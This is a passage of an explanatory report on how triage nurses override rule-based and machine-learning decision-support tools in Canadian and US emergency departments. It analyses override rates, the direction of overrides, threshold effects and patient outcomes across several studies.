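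Crowding could also lead nurses to assign less urgent levels, as Grafstein and colleagues warn. Dong mentions an informal poll in which colleagues described patients being deliberately under-triaged so that they could sit in the waiting room. If the Edmonton duty nurses did this, they rarely did it by overriding the tool, since they made only 10 downward overrides in 1,068 visits. They may instead have entered information that led the tool to recommend a less urgent level. That would explain their less urgent final levels, but hurried interviews that missed things would explain them equally well.

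#### The effort of an override

Nurses can accept the proposed level with no further work, but to override it they must choose another level and give a reason. Earlier research had found that eTRIAGE did not lengthen triage, but it looked at whole assessments rather than the extra work of overriding. In *Impact of an Electronic Decision-Support System on Nursing Triage Process* (2020), eight nurses thought aloud while they triaged mock patients with eCTAS, Ontario's later software, and the researchers found usability problems with both data entry and overrides.

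Effort could explain the lopsided gap if nurses under pressure save it for patients who might be in danger. They would probably still override a recommendation that seemed not urgent enough, but might accept one that seemed slightly too urgent for a sore knee. For limb complaints without an injury, study nurses overrode nine of 68 recommendations and duty nurses only one, which is at least compatible with this explanation. But Dong and colleagues do not break overrides down by both complaint and direction, so it isn't clear how many of the nine were downward.

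A questionnaire for the spring round asked how often nurses who disagreed with eTRIAGE did not override it. The thesis reproduces the form but not the answers, so the 97.8% agreement rate at the triage desk could include many cases in which nurses disagreed but left the recommendation unchanged.

#### Confidence and practice

The evidence that practice caused the difference is weaker. In early 2003, before the hospital adopted the software, study nurses with a single three-hour training session overrode 51 of 693 recommendations, or 7.4%. In spring 2004, when the study nurses had much more experience with eTRIAGE, they overrode 7.7%. The eight volunteer duty nurses received extra teaching and were already experienced in triage, but still overrode only 2.7% of recommendations.

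Practice may have affected the direction of overrides, however. The early overrides split almost evenly, with 25 upward and 26 downward, but nearly three quarters were downward in the later study. Nurses may take longer to become comfortable overriding recommendations they consider overcautious than to learn the software. With only two study nurses, though, the pattern could also reflect one person's habit.

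A simpler difference between the groups is that only the duty nurses' decisions had consequences. If a duty nurse lowered a patient from level 2 to level 3, that patient might wait longer, and the nurse would be answerable if something went wrong. This fits the spring figures particularly well, since the two groups raised levels about equally often but differed in how often they lowered them. The study can't separate this effect from those of effort or more urgent proposals, but it is a good reason not to assume that duty nurses would match the study nurses' 9% if they had more time.

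### Whether the levels were right

Dong and colleagues did not follow up the patients whose triage levels nurses changed, so their study does not show whether any of the 121 overrides improved triage.

Dong compared final levels with outcomes for 29,346 adult visits to the same department in the first half of 2004. The levels sorted patients reasonably well. Compared with level 3 patients, those at level 2 had 2.2 times the odds of admission and those at level 4 had about a third of the odds. Seventy patients died in the department, including four at level 3 and two at level 4. Dong did not separate accepted recommendations from overrides, either overall or for those six deaths. If the duty nurses had overridden the tool at their usual rate, about 660 of the visits would have involved an override. A later Canadian study, which Physician's Weekly summarises, did compare outcomes for nurse-changed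 and computer-generated levels.

The best evidence on whether the software's advice was worth accepting comes from the early 2003 comparison, published as *Emergency triage* (2005). Duty nurses triaged patients from memory, as usual, and study nurses then assessed the same patients with eTRIAGE. The duty nurses put 94% of patients at level 3 or 4 and only 19 of 693 at level 2, while the study nurses put 121 at level 2. The duty nurses seem to have reserved level 2 for patients who already looked very ill, since the hospital admitted 74% of their level 2 patients, compared with 37% of the study nurses'.

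A panel of five triage specialists then used the nurses' notes to assign levels to 97 randomly selected patients. The panel agreed more closely with the study nurses using eTRIAGE (unweighted kappa 0.43) than with the duty nurses working from memory (0.26). The panel put about a quarter of these patients at level 2, close to the study nurses' 21%.

That result favours the software, but several things weaken it. The margins of error overlap, and the difference disappeared when agreement within one level counted as a match. The panel members had been working on revisions to CTAS and its complaint list, so they were likely to favour a tool that applied CTAS closely. They also read both nurses' notes without seeing the patient, and Dong expected this to draw them towards whichever nurse had recorded the more urgent sign. Several of the researchers had received grants to develop eTRIAGE, and another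 maintained it.

Comparing the duty nurses' ratings before and after the hospital adopted eTRIAGE gives a rough idea of how much the software changed their decisions, which can't be seen from their few overrides. When they triaged from memory, they rated 3.6% of patients as high acuity. In autumn 2003, using the software, they rated 14% as high acuity. The comparison has no control group, and it involves different patients at a different time of year, but the season is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

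## Overrides in 229,744 Canadian emergency visits

A much larger Canadian study, published in the Journal of Emergency Medicine in 2022, did compare outcomes by the triage level the nurse assigned and by the level the computer recommended. It covered all adult emergency visits to one tertiary hospital (a large centre that takes referrals from smaller ones), which used a rule-based electronic CTAS tool. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, nurses changed the tool's recommended level in 19,566 of 229,744 visits (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one.

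These working triage nurses overrode the software nearly four times as often as the duty nurses in Edmonton, so rule-based software doesn't always lead to override rates as low as Edmonton's. The summary gives no reasons for the overrides. The tool may have been easier to override, or it may have suited its patients less well.

The summary also omits the hospital's name, the exact split between upward and downward changes, and the outcome rates. In *Impact of Pain Assessment on Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale Prediction*, Davis, Ju and colleagues (2022) analysed 229,744 adult visits to a tertiary emergency department, the same number as in this study, so the two studies probably share their data. Four of the five researchers on the 2022 paper worked in Montreal, two of them at the research institute of the Jewish General Hospital, so the hospital is likely in Montreal, but that paper's abstract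 doesn't name it either.

### How the comparison worked

The researchers analyzed the 19,566 visits in which the nurse had overridden the computer's level, excluding the 210,178 in which the nurse had accepted it. They grouped the overridden visits by the computer's level and calculated how often patients in each group were admitted, needed a consultation with the intensive-care team, or died. They then repeated the calculation with the same visits grouped by the nurse's level.

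The three outcomes were at least as common among patients the nurses placed in levels 1 and 2 as among those the computer placed there. At levels 4 and 5, they were less common among patients placed there by the nurses than by the computer. The researchers concluded that triage with nurses supervising the software seemed safer than the algorithm alone.

An invented set of 1,000 changed visits shows how such a result can arise.

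| Computer's level | Nurse's level | Visits | Intensive-care consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 450 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 300 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 150 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 5 |

The computer rates 450 of these patients as low acuity, and 4% of them need a consultation. The nurses rate 150 as low acuity, and 2% of them need one. Among patients rated high acuity, the rate is 5% for the computer's ratings and 8% for the nurses'. The study found this same pattern, with consultations less common at low acuity and more common at high acuity under the nurses' ratings than under the computer's.

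Low-acuity patients wait longest, so a patient who will soon need intensive care is in most danger when triaged as low acuity. In the example, nurses moved 18 such patients out of low acuity and three into it, leaving 15 fewer. Fewer bad outcomes at the nurses' levels 4 and 5 therefore suggest that their changes made those levels safer.

### What the result supports

The computer's low-acuity group consists of patients whom nurses moved out of low acuity, and the nurses' group consists of those they moved into it. Patients moved between levels 4 and 5 belong to both. So the study shows that the patients whom nurses moved up out of low acuity were sicker than those they moved down into it.

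This is still stronger evidence for the nurses' judgment than it may seem, because random changes would have produced the opposite result. If the computer's levels sorted patients by severity at all, patients moved down at random would on average have been sicker than those moved up at random from low acuity.

Davis and colleagues found that the standard CTAS levels distinguished patients who had a given outcome from those who did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the levels scored 0.81 for death within 72 hours, 0.77 for intensive-care consultation and 0.64 for admission. If these are the same visits, the nurses' choices reversed the order that random changes would have produced.

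#### Downward changes

The result is much less informative about downward changes. In the example, patients moved down to level 4 needed a consultation half as often as those moved up out of it, but that is a weak test. A better comparison would be with patients whom both the computer and the nurse put at level 4, but the study left them out. If only 0.5% of them needed a consultation, the patients moved down were four times as likely to need one. A hospital that allowed only upward changes would have moved the same 18 patients who needed a consultation out of low acuity, without moving three others who needed one in. It would also have kept another 147 patients at level 3, perhaps unnecessarily.

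Rates alone don't show how many endangered patients remained at low acuity, either. That number must have fallen if nurses moved more patients out of the low-acuity group than into it and the rate was lower among those moved in than among those moved out. Nurses probably did move more patients out, since most changes were upward. But many of the upward changes may have been from level 3 to level 2, which doesn't affect the low-acuity group. Checking this requires the split by level.

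#### The 210,178 unchanged visits

The nurses' levels and the computer's are identical in the unchanged visits, so leaving those visits out doesn't bias the difference between the two. But it makes it harder to judge how much the difference matters. For example, moving five patients who later died out of low acuity would be a large improvement if six such patients had been placed there, but a small one if there had been 60. The comparison also leaves out every case in which the nurse accepted a wrong level.

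#### Effects of the level itself

The triage level a nurse assigned may also have affected some of the outcomes. A doctor who sees a patient in an acute bed, triaged at level 2, may be quicker to call the intensive-care team or arrange admission. That would make the nurses' upward changes look more accurate than they were.

Deaths are harder to explain this way, because any effect of faster or slower care on them would work against the observed pattern. That makes deaths the most persuasive of the three outcomes, but they are probably also the rarest, and the summary gives neither their number nor a margin of error.

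#### Pain

Pain can raise a patient's CTAS level. In the study by Davis and colleagues, 60% of patients reported some pain, with an average score of 5.6 out of 10. The scores had almost no correlation with admission, intensive-care consultation or death. When the researchers recalculated every level as if nobody had reported pain, the levels predicted all three outcomes slightly better (0.86 instead of 0.81 for death), though the researchers considered the gain too small to matter clinically.

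A nurse who assigns a less urgent level to a patient with a high pain score will therefore usually seem correct when judged by these outcomes, even if the patient needed quick pain relief.

#### "The algorithm alone"

No patient in the study was triaged by the algorithm alone. The software bases its recommendation on what a nurse enters, and these nurses knew they could change the result. Without that option, some might have entered different information to get the level they wanted. The study supports letting nurses correct the software, but it didn't test what would happen if a hospital stopped them.

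### Ontario's eCTAS

Ontario allows nurses to override its triage software, eCTAS, in only one direction. McLeod's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool* (2020), describes how the province came to build it. In 2010, Ontario's auditor general reported that 38% of emergency patients were under-triaged, and in 2015 the government agreed to pay for a standard electronic tool. The developers based eCTAS on the idea behind Edmonton's eTRIAGE. By February 2020, it was running in 115 emergency departments, more than 90% of those in the province.

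A nurse can change the level that eCTAS calculates to a more urgent one and give an explanation, but cannot change it to a less urgent one.

All eCTAS overrides are therefore upward. A nurse who thinks the recommended level is too urgent can only accept it or change the entries behind it, and neither would count as an override. The large study's finding that most changes were upward is more informative about nurses' judgment, because nurses there could evidently lower levels too.

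#### Figures that look like override rates

McLeod's three studies of the rollout measured agreement with an expert, variation in triage levels between hospitals, and effects on admissions and waiting. None was designed to count overrides or record the reasons for them. McLeod calls for research on whether overrides are related to particular complaints, particular groups of patients, bias, or inconsistencies in CTAS.

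Two figures in the thesis look like override rates but are not. The thesis states that, with eCTAS in use, nurses gave 9% of level 4 patients and nearly 20% of level 5 patients a more urgent level than eCTAS suggested, but these figures match a table that compares the nurses with a human auditor, not with the software. The auditor, the province's chief CTAS trainer, listened to triage interviews at seven hospitals and assigned levels independently. Nurses chose a more urgent level than the auditor for 14 of 155 patients at level 4 (9.0%) and 14 of 71 at level 5 (19.7%). Some of those differences may have come from overrides, but others may have come from different entries or the auditor's own judgement.

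The same tables do contain limited evidence that the upward-only rule had an effect. Before eCTAS, nurses chose a more urgent level than the auditor 90 times and a less urgent one 95 times, out of 752 patients. With eCTAS, the counts were 38 and 16, out of 739. Disagreements became much rarer, and most of the remaining ones were upward, as one would expect if nurses could only raise the software's level. But the nurses knew someone was watching them, and the tables don't show which of the 38 levels involved an override.

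#### The spread between hospitals

McLeod tested whether hospitals had become more alike by comparing 363,214 visits for 16 common complaints from before and after 35 emergency departments adopted eCTAS. For each complaint, McLeod calculated how far a hospital's share of patients at each triage level was from the average across all 35 hospitals, then added up the differences.

One hospital, for example, put 51.7% of its breathless patients at level 2 before eCTAS, compared with 41.4% across all the hospitals. Its differences from the overall percentages at the five levels added up to 20.6 percentage points. About half that, or 10% of its breathless patients, would have needed a different level for the hospital to match the overall pattern.

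| Complaint | Average gap before eCTAS (points) | Average gap with eCTAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain with cardiac features | 27 | 1 |
| Limb weakness or stroke symptoms | 41 | 29 |
| Fever | 37 | 27 |
| Shortness of breath | 30 | 22 |
| Confusion | 32 | 31 |
| Vertigo | 26 | 29 |

Triage became clearly more consistent for six of the 16 complaints: the first four in the table, plus fainting and high blood sugar. The other ten, including confusion and vertigo, showed no clear change. For cardiac chest pain, triage ended up so similar across hospitals that nurses must have either rarely overridden the software or overridden it about equally often at every hospital.

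Much of the remaining spread seems to depend on what nurses entered. A breathless patient who looks well and has normal vital signs may be a level 4, while one with asthma, moderate distress and a fever is a level 2. If the nurse enters only "shortness of breath", with no modifiers, the software can't distinguish the two patients. Hospitals where nurses used fewer modifiers were further from the overall pattern (the correlation was −0.85 for shortness of breath and −0.83 for fever). Poor training could explain both the missing modifiers and the unusual levels, so the correlation doesn't prove that entering more modifiers would correct the levels. Still, as in Edmonton, override counts would miss much of this variation.

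#### Less urgent levels

More consistent triage levels aren't necessarily correct. In McLeod's analysis of 354,176 visits to 31 departments for the same complaints, the share of patients at level 2 fell from 47.1% to 43.9% after the departments adopted eCTAS, while the share at level 4 rose from 5.2% to 9.0%. The overall admission rate hardly changed (26.2% before and 26.0% after), but admission became more common among patients at levels 3 and 4. Patients at level 4 also waited longer for a doctor.

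This would make level 4 look less safe by the method of the 229,744-visit study, but it may not be, since many patients who need a hospital bed can safely wait for one, and McLeod leaves open whether the reclassification was appropriate. The comparison also had no control group. But if eCTAS does place some patients too low, upward overrides are the obvious way for nurses to correct it, so it would be valuable to count them and track those patients' outcomes.

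Hospital funding is another reason to record why nurses override. Ontario funds about 85% of its larger emergency departments through a formula that includes their mix of CTAS levels, so a hospital might receive more money if its nurses assign more urgent levels. McLeod's results don't suggest that nurses acted on this incentive, and levels became less urgent overall.

### Overrides that make up for outdated software

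Some overrides involve no clinical disagreement with the triage scale. Southern Health in Manitoba asked for such overrides when its software, EDIS, lacked new CTAS modifiers. EDIS also lacked several new complaints, such as heat-related illness and leg swelling, which nurses couldn't use until the software was updated. Many of these complaints dated from 2016 but were still missing when the region wrote its guidance, which mentions a 2025 booklet.

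For example, the usual fever threshold for adults is 38°C, but CTAS advises nurses to consider 37.5°C a fever in frail elderly patients or where infection is possible, because older people often run lower temperatures. EDIS doesn't flag a fever at 37.5°C, so Southern Health tells nurses to override manually if they consider that temperature a fever.

An 88-year-old woman from a nursing home might arrive with a cough and a temperature of 37.7°C. The software would find no fever and propose level 4, and the nurse would assign a more urgent level. The nurse would be following CTAS more closely than the software, even though the override looks like a disagreement with the rules. Once the hospital updated the software, the override would disappear without any change in the nurse's opinion of such patients. A fall in the override rate after an update therefore doesn't show that nurses trust the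 software more.

Southern Health's advice on pain concerns clinical judgement. If a patient's pain score doesn't match how the patient looks, the nurse may lower the acuity level by only one step. The nurse may raise it by any number of steps if they suspect a threat to life or limb. These local rules also partly determine how many overrides go in each direction.

Workarounds like the one for fever would mostly be upward and would move up patients who are frailer than the software's level suggests, so they could produce the pattern found in the 229,744 visits. There is no sign that the hospital's software was out of date, but without the reasons for the changes, nobody can tell how much of the nurses' advantage an update would have provided. The woman with the cough benefits either way, but the distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to fix its software or rely on nurses to correct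 it. The hospital could run the updated rules on old entries and count how many of the nurses' overrides they reproduce.

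## Johns Hopkins: a machine-learning tool in place of the Emergency Severity Index

Around the start of 2017, the emergency department at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore replaced ESI with a machine-learning tool. The tool predicts how likely a patient is to need intensive care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed, and recommends a triage level from 1 to 5. Nurses could no longer check a recommendation against written criteria, as Canadian nurses could with CTAS. According to *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), a trade report based on interviews with Hopkins staff, nurses agreed with 85% of recommendations and overrode 15%.

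That override rate is nearly twice the 8.5% in the large Canadian study. Neither the trade report nor later accounts by the tool's developers say how many overrides were upward or what happened to the patients.

### From HopScore to TriageGO

Scott Levin, a Hopkins researcher in medicine and engineering, and his colleagues first called the tool HopScore. They wanted to divide level 3, where very sick patients wait alongside others who will go home in two hours. According to their grant proposal, reproduced on Grantome, 57% of patients at the urban hospital and 64% at a community hospital in the same system were assigned to that level. The proposal describes HopScore as a decision tree, a single series of branching questions. The team later built the tool into the hospital's electronic records as E-triage and used machine learning to produce the recommendations, according to *HopScore*, a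 project summary from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the work.

Levin co-founded StoCastic in 2017 to develop the commercial version, TriageGO, and the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter had bought the company by late 2022, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). By then three Hopkins emergency departments used the tool, as did hospitals in Florida and Connecticut.

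Most of the evidence on the tool comes from people who stand to gain from its sales. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* discloses that Levin, his colleague Jeremiah Hinson and the university are entitled to royalties. Both men now work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter.

### How the model arrives at a level

The nurse asks about the complaint and takes vital signs, much as under ESI. The model uses:

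- age and sex
- how the patient arrived, for example on foot or by ambulance
- the main complaint
- heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure
- active medical problems, which the software takes from the patient's record.

Hinson told Relias Media that the developers deliberately chose information that triage nurses already collected. How the patient looks is not on the list.

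The model is a random forest, which is a set of many decision trees. One tree might sort a patient first by whether their heart rate is above 100, then by whether they are over 65, and so on until the patient is grouped with past patients who had similar values. If 4% of that group went to intensive care, the tree's estimate is 4%. Other trees sort by different criteria, and the forest combines their estimates into one probability.

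It does this separately for three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission to hospital.

The software then converts the three probabilities into a level. A high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery puts a patient in level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the risk of admission determines whether the patient gets level 3, 4 or 5. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues, 2021), a review that Levin and Hinson co-wrote, gives the threshold for level 1 as a risk of critical care or an emergency procedure above 15%. The other thresholds are harder to find, and Beckman Coulter's white paper *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients* (2023) leaves the values out of its diagram as proprietary.

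The table fills the gaps with invented thresholds, to show how the conversion works.

| Level | Rule, applied from the top down | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk of critical care or emergency surgery above 15% | Published |
| 2 | Either of those risks above 5% | Invented |
| 3 | Risk of admission above 10% | Invented |
| 4 | Risk of admission above 3% | Invented |
| 5 | Everyone else | Invented |

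In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old woman with diabetes walks in with abdominal pain, a heart rate of 98 and a temperature of 37.6°C. The model estimates her risk of critical care at 2%, of emergency surgery at 4% and of admission at 38%. The first two risks are below the 5% threshold for level 2, but her risk of admission is well above the 10% threshold for level 3, so the software recommends level 3.

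The nurse sees the level within seconds, along with a short explanation. The software calculates how much each input raised or lowered the patient's estimated risk (using a method called Shapley values) and puts the result into words. For this woman, the explanation might include her complaint and her diabetes. It can't include that she is bent double and winces whenever she moves, which suggests that the lining of her abdomen is inflamed. A nurse who notices that would have good reason to override the software and assign level 2.

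### The 2018 validation

Levin, Toerper and colleagues (2018) ran the main published test of the model on records of 172,726 past adult visits to an urban and a community emergency department. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* compares the model's levels with the ESI levels that nurses had assigned. The nurses never saw the model's levels, so the study could not measure how often nurses would override them.

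The model's scores for predicting the outcomes ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance). It identified patients with those outcomes at least as well as ESI did at both hospitals.

Nurses had placed over 65% of visits at level 3. The model would have moved 14,326 of those patients to a more urgent level.

| | All ESI level 3 patients | Those the model would have moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care or emergency procedure | 1.7% | 6.2% |
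| Admission to hospital | 18.9% | 45.4% |

By these percentages, about 890 of the 14,326 patients needed critical care or an emergency procedure, a little under half of all the level 3 patients who did. The other 13,400 or so needed neither, although many were admitted.

Levin and colleagues set the thresholds so that the model put the same share of patients at each level as the nurses had. This made the comparison fair in one important respect, because the model couldn't identify more critical patients simply by rating more people as urgent.

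The outcomes still favoured the model, since it was built to predict them and ESI was not. Levin and colleagues also checked two blood results that the model didn't predict: troponin, which rises with heart damage, and lactate, which can rise in severe infection. This check reduces the model's advantage a little, but doctors order those tests mainly for patients they are already worried about.

The study can't show what nurses would have done with the recommendations. They might have accepted the move for most of the 890 and rejected it for most of the others, which would have been better than the model alone, but they might equally have rejected the wrong ones.

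### What Hopkins reported after the launch

#### Fewer patients at level 3

Levin's team presented the prospective evaluation at an emergency physicians' conference in 2018. It compared patients triaged with ESI before the launch to those triaged with the tool afterwards. Level 3 assignments fell by 17% and low-acuity assignments rose by 56%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours*.

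These are relative changes. In Beckman Coulter's white paper, the share of patients at level 3 fell from between 65% and 70% to about 55%, which fits the 17%. The 2017 trade report describes a larger fall, from 70% to 50%, while the grant proposal gave a starting share of only 57% at the urban hospital. The share clearly fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Hinson and Levin wrote in ACEP Now that the shift out of level 3 was mainly to levels 4 and 5. Heather Gardner, who managed the department's clinical informatics, said in the trade report that the use of level 5 rose from under 1% of patients to almost 10%.

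The drop in level 3's share is better evidence than the override rate that the tool changed nurses' decisions. If that share fell from 65% of patients to 55% and the patients were similar, at least one in ten got a different level than they would have under ESI. By the trade report's figures, it was at least one in five.

However, some of that change comes from what the levels now mean, so a nurse could judge a patient exactly as before and still assign a different level. Under ESI, a young man with a headache who needs blood tests and a scan is a level 3 because he will use two resources. Under the new tool, he can be a level 4 because he will almost certainly go home. Sophia Henry, the department's triage coordinator, says in the white paper that nurses now think about the likelihood of admission instead of the work a patient will require.

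#### Waiting times

AHRQ reports that the time to an admission decision fell by 58 minutes and the time from arrival to seeing a clinician fell by 10 minutes, while the time from arrival to discharge didn't change. The white paper puts the first reduction at 35 minutes and doesn't explain the difference. Either would be a large gain for a tool that only affects the first few minutes of a visit. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as extra staff or fewer patients.

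Hinson and Levin also state in ACEP Now that the department identified critically ill patients more reliably and used levels 4 and 5 more often without adding risk for patients at those levels. If so, the nurses and the tool together did better than ESI. That doesn't show that the overrides helped, because the department might have done just as well, or better, if nurses had accepted every recommendation.

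#### Two agreement figures

The 85% agreement rate comes from the trade report. Fierce Healthcare reports Levin saying only that nurses typically agree. AHRQ's 80% "concordance" is a different measure. It compares the tool's levels with the ESI levels that nurses also assigned to each patient during the evaluation.

A nurse could give the young man with the headache ESI level 3 and accept the tool's level 4 without contradicting herself. His visit would then count as agreement in the first figure and disagreement in the second. AHRQ's summary also doesn't state whether nurses chose the ESI level before or after they saw the recommendation, so the 80% may not reflect their independent judgement.

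The white paper claims that consistency between nurses at Hopkins reached 70% to 85%, compared with less than 60% for ESI in a multinational study. Automation bias would also make nurses more consistent, so higher consistency isn't necessarily a sign of better triage.

#### Why nurses overrode

Nurses who override the tool record why, and Levin said that his team used their reasons to improve it. The developers' accounts don't include a count of those reasons. Henry described the typical case as one in which the computer rates a patient a solid 4, but the nurse can see that the patient is sicker than that. Without a count, it isn't safe to assume that most of the 15% were upward overrides like this one, based on the patient's appearance.

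Henry also recalled that nurses were hesitant at first. At Hopkins, working in triage is a mark of clinical skill, and they worried that the program might make triage nurses unnecessary. Henry adopted it late and now says she loves it. If her colleagues also accepted it gradually, the override rate would have been higher in the early months, and an overall figure of 15% would not show that.

The software can limit overrides. Hinson told Relias Media that most hospitals using the tool let nurses move a patient only one level up or down from the recommendation. A nurse who thinks a level 4 patient belongs at level 2 would have to choose level 3 or find a way around the rule. Choosing level 3 would make the disagreement look smaller in the records than it was.

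### How thresholds change the override rate

The woman with abdominal pain had a 4% risk of emergency surgery, just under the invented 5% threshold for level 2. If the hospital lowered that threshold to 3%, the software would recommend level 2. The nurse would then agree with the software instead of overriding it, even though her judgement of the patient had not changed.

The effect across a whole department can be large. In another invented example, nurses working alone and the software would each place 200 of 1,000 patients at low acuity, and they would agree on 170 of them. To send more patients to the fast track, the hospital then raises the cutoff between levels 3 and 4 from a 10% admission risk to 15%. That adds 150 patients to the software's low-acuity group, only 20 of whom the nurses would have placed there.

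| | Threshold at 10% | Threshold at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Software's low-acuity patients | 200 | 350 |
| Nurses would move up out of low acuity | 30 | 160 |
| Nurses would move down into low acuity | 30 | 10 |
| Total disagreements | 60 (6%) | 170 (17%) |

Disagreements have nearly tripled, and almost all of them are now upward, even though the nurses haven't changed. A manager who saw only the override rates might conclude that the nurses had become more cautious or had stopped trusting the software. A hospital could also raise its agreement rate by choosing thresholds that match its nurses' habits, without making any prediction more accurate.

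Hopkins deliberately chose thresholds that differed from its nurses' habits. The white paper compares the old ESI distribution with a "targeted acuity distribution" for the tool. The main reason for adopting the tool was to assign fewer patients to level 3, so its recommendations were bound to differ from some of the nurses' judgments. The 15% override rate partly reflects how much the hospital wanted to change triage decisions, and partly how much change the nurses would accept.

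The developers also tune the model itself to each hospital, so rates from different hospitals are hard to compare. Levin said, for example, that patients who arrive by ambulance at Howard County General Hospital, a community hospital, are usually quite sick by local standards, while some people take an ambulance to the Johns Hopkins Hospital emergency department to get food. The same patient could therefore get different recommendations at the two hospitals, and a nurse who worked at both might override more often at one.

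Override rates are also hard to compare over time because the team kept revising the tool in response to nurses' reasons for overriding it. An update can make some overrides unnecessary, as with the outdated software in Manitoba. To interpret a falling override rate, a hospital would need to know which version of the model and which thresholds were in use on each date.

### Telling nurses what happened to their patients

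Triage nurses make many quick decisions and rarely learn how they turned out. Hinson, who thinks this feedback matters a great deal, told Relias Media that a nurse should know if a patient she placed at level 4 went quickly to intensive care, or if someone who seemed fine and went home came back two days later with a serious diagnosis. Electronic records make such cases easy to find because they timestamp the triage level and later events.

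At Hopkins, quality and nursing leaders receive the tool's data on patient outcomes and use them in what Hinson and Levin call practice-based learning. Their article doesn't report how often individual nurses receive their own results, or whether anyone's overrides became more accurate.

The white paper advises hospitals to share agreement rates with nursing and department leaders to show improvement. But if managers treat a higher rate as progress, nurses may stop overriding the tool. Telling nurses about patient outcomes is more useful, though the cases Hinson mentions are all ones where the patient turned out sicker than expected. A nurse who hears only about those might start rating everyone as more urgent.

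Single cases can also mislead. If patients like this one have a 1% risk of needing intensive care, about one in a hundred placed at level 4 will need it, even if level 4 was a reasonable choice for all of them. A fairer review would include accepted recommendations and both upward and downward overrides, regardless of what happened to the patients.

A department can review triage decisions with its nurses without the software. Chris Dellinger, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, ran a West Virginia emergency department that used ESI, and told Relias Media that she pulled several charts every month to go through with the triage nurses. The Hopkins tool adds a record of its own recommendation for each visit, so a nurse who overrode it can also find out whether accepting it would have been better for the patient.

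## Three emergency departments at Yale New Haven Health

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health system in Connecticut started using TriageGO, the commercial version of the Johns Hopkins tool. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025), Taylor, Chmura and colleagues compared 174,648 visits from before and after the launch. Unlike the Hopkins accounts, the paper also groups nurses by how often they agreed with the tool and compares each group's triage with the algorithm's own.

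Nurses who often agreed with the algorithm generally did better than it did, and those who seldom agreed did worse. This result doesn't support the conclusion that nurses should agree more.

### What the nurse saw

As at Hopkins, the screen showed the nurse a recommended level with a short explanation in plain language. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press report that quotes the paper at length, the software then prompted the nurse to agree or disagree, and the nurse assigned a level as usual. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes the nurses as free to depart from the recommendation, but doesn't mention the one-level limit that Hinson said most hospitals using the tool impose.

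The nurses saw the tool's recommended acuity level before they chose the final one, so any nurse who chose a different level was overriding the tool. But the hospital has no record of what level a nurse would have chosen without seeing the recommendation.

In Edmonton, nurses had to do extra work only if they overrode the software's level. The Yale nurses had to answer a question whether they agreed or disagreed, which may have made disagreeing a little easier. However, pressing "agree" doesn't show that a nurse thought carefully about the recommendation.

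Each of the three departments had its own version of the model, trained on local patient data. Taylor and colleagues suggest that tools like this may work best when hospitals fit them to each site.

### Triage before and after the launch

The study covered the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department's launch. The high-acuity shares in the table are calculated from the counts at the other levels. The critical-care figures and the two shorter times come from a summary by iatroX, a company that runs a clinical reference service for doctors.

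| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| High acuity (levels 1 and 2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Low acuity (levels 4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients rated high acuity | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median time from arrival to first care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median time to a decision on where the patient goes next | 190 minutes | 182 minutes |
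| Median total stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses with the tool identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, even though the share of patients they rated as high-acuity fell by about 9% in relative terms. Triage missed 16.9% of these critical patients, down from 21.2%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

According to the press report, the tool also led to more older patients being assigned high acuity and more young ones low acuity. Shortness of breath became more common among high-acuity patients, and chest pain among low-acuity ones.

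The median stay in the departments fell by 19 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the tool.

The figures for the sickest patients are less clear. According to the press report, high-acuity patients moved on to critical care more than two hours sooner. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a notice for a webinar by the developers, gives a 17.3% faster "time-to-care" for the critically ill, with a median of 58 minutes. If 58 minutes is the reduction, the original interval was about 335 minutes. That is more likely the time until the patient left for a ward or an intensive-care bed, since it is too long to be the wait to first see a doctor. Better triage could shorten it, but so could having more free beds in those units.

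#### Winter before, summer after

The study had no control group, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have distorted the comparison. Staggering the launch across departments may not have reduced this problem much, because the first and last departments seem to have launched at similar times of year, on 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. In both, the 180 days before launch ran from autumn into spring, and the 180 days after ran from spring into autumn. The first department's earlier period also included the Covid-19 winter of 2020–21.

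The season is unlikely to explain why the low-acuity share rose by nearly half, which is the kind of change the developers designed the tool to produce. It could explain part of the four-point gain in sensitivity, because critically ill patients with winter chest infections may be easier or harder to recognise at triage than those with summer injuries and heatstroke.

### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who seldom did

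As at Hopkins, the improvement in triage after the launch doesn't show whether the nurses' overrides helped. The comparison between groups of nurses is more direct evidence.

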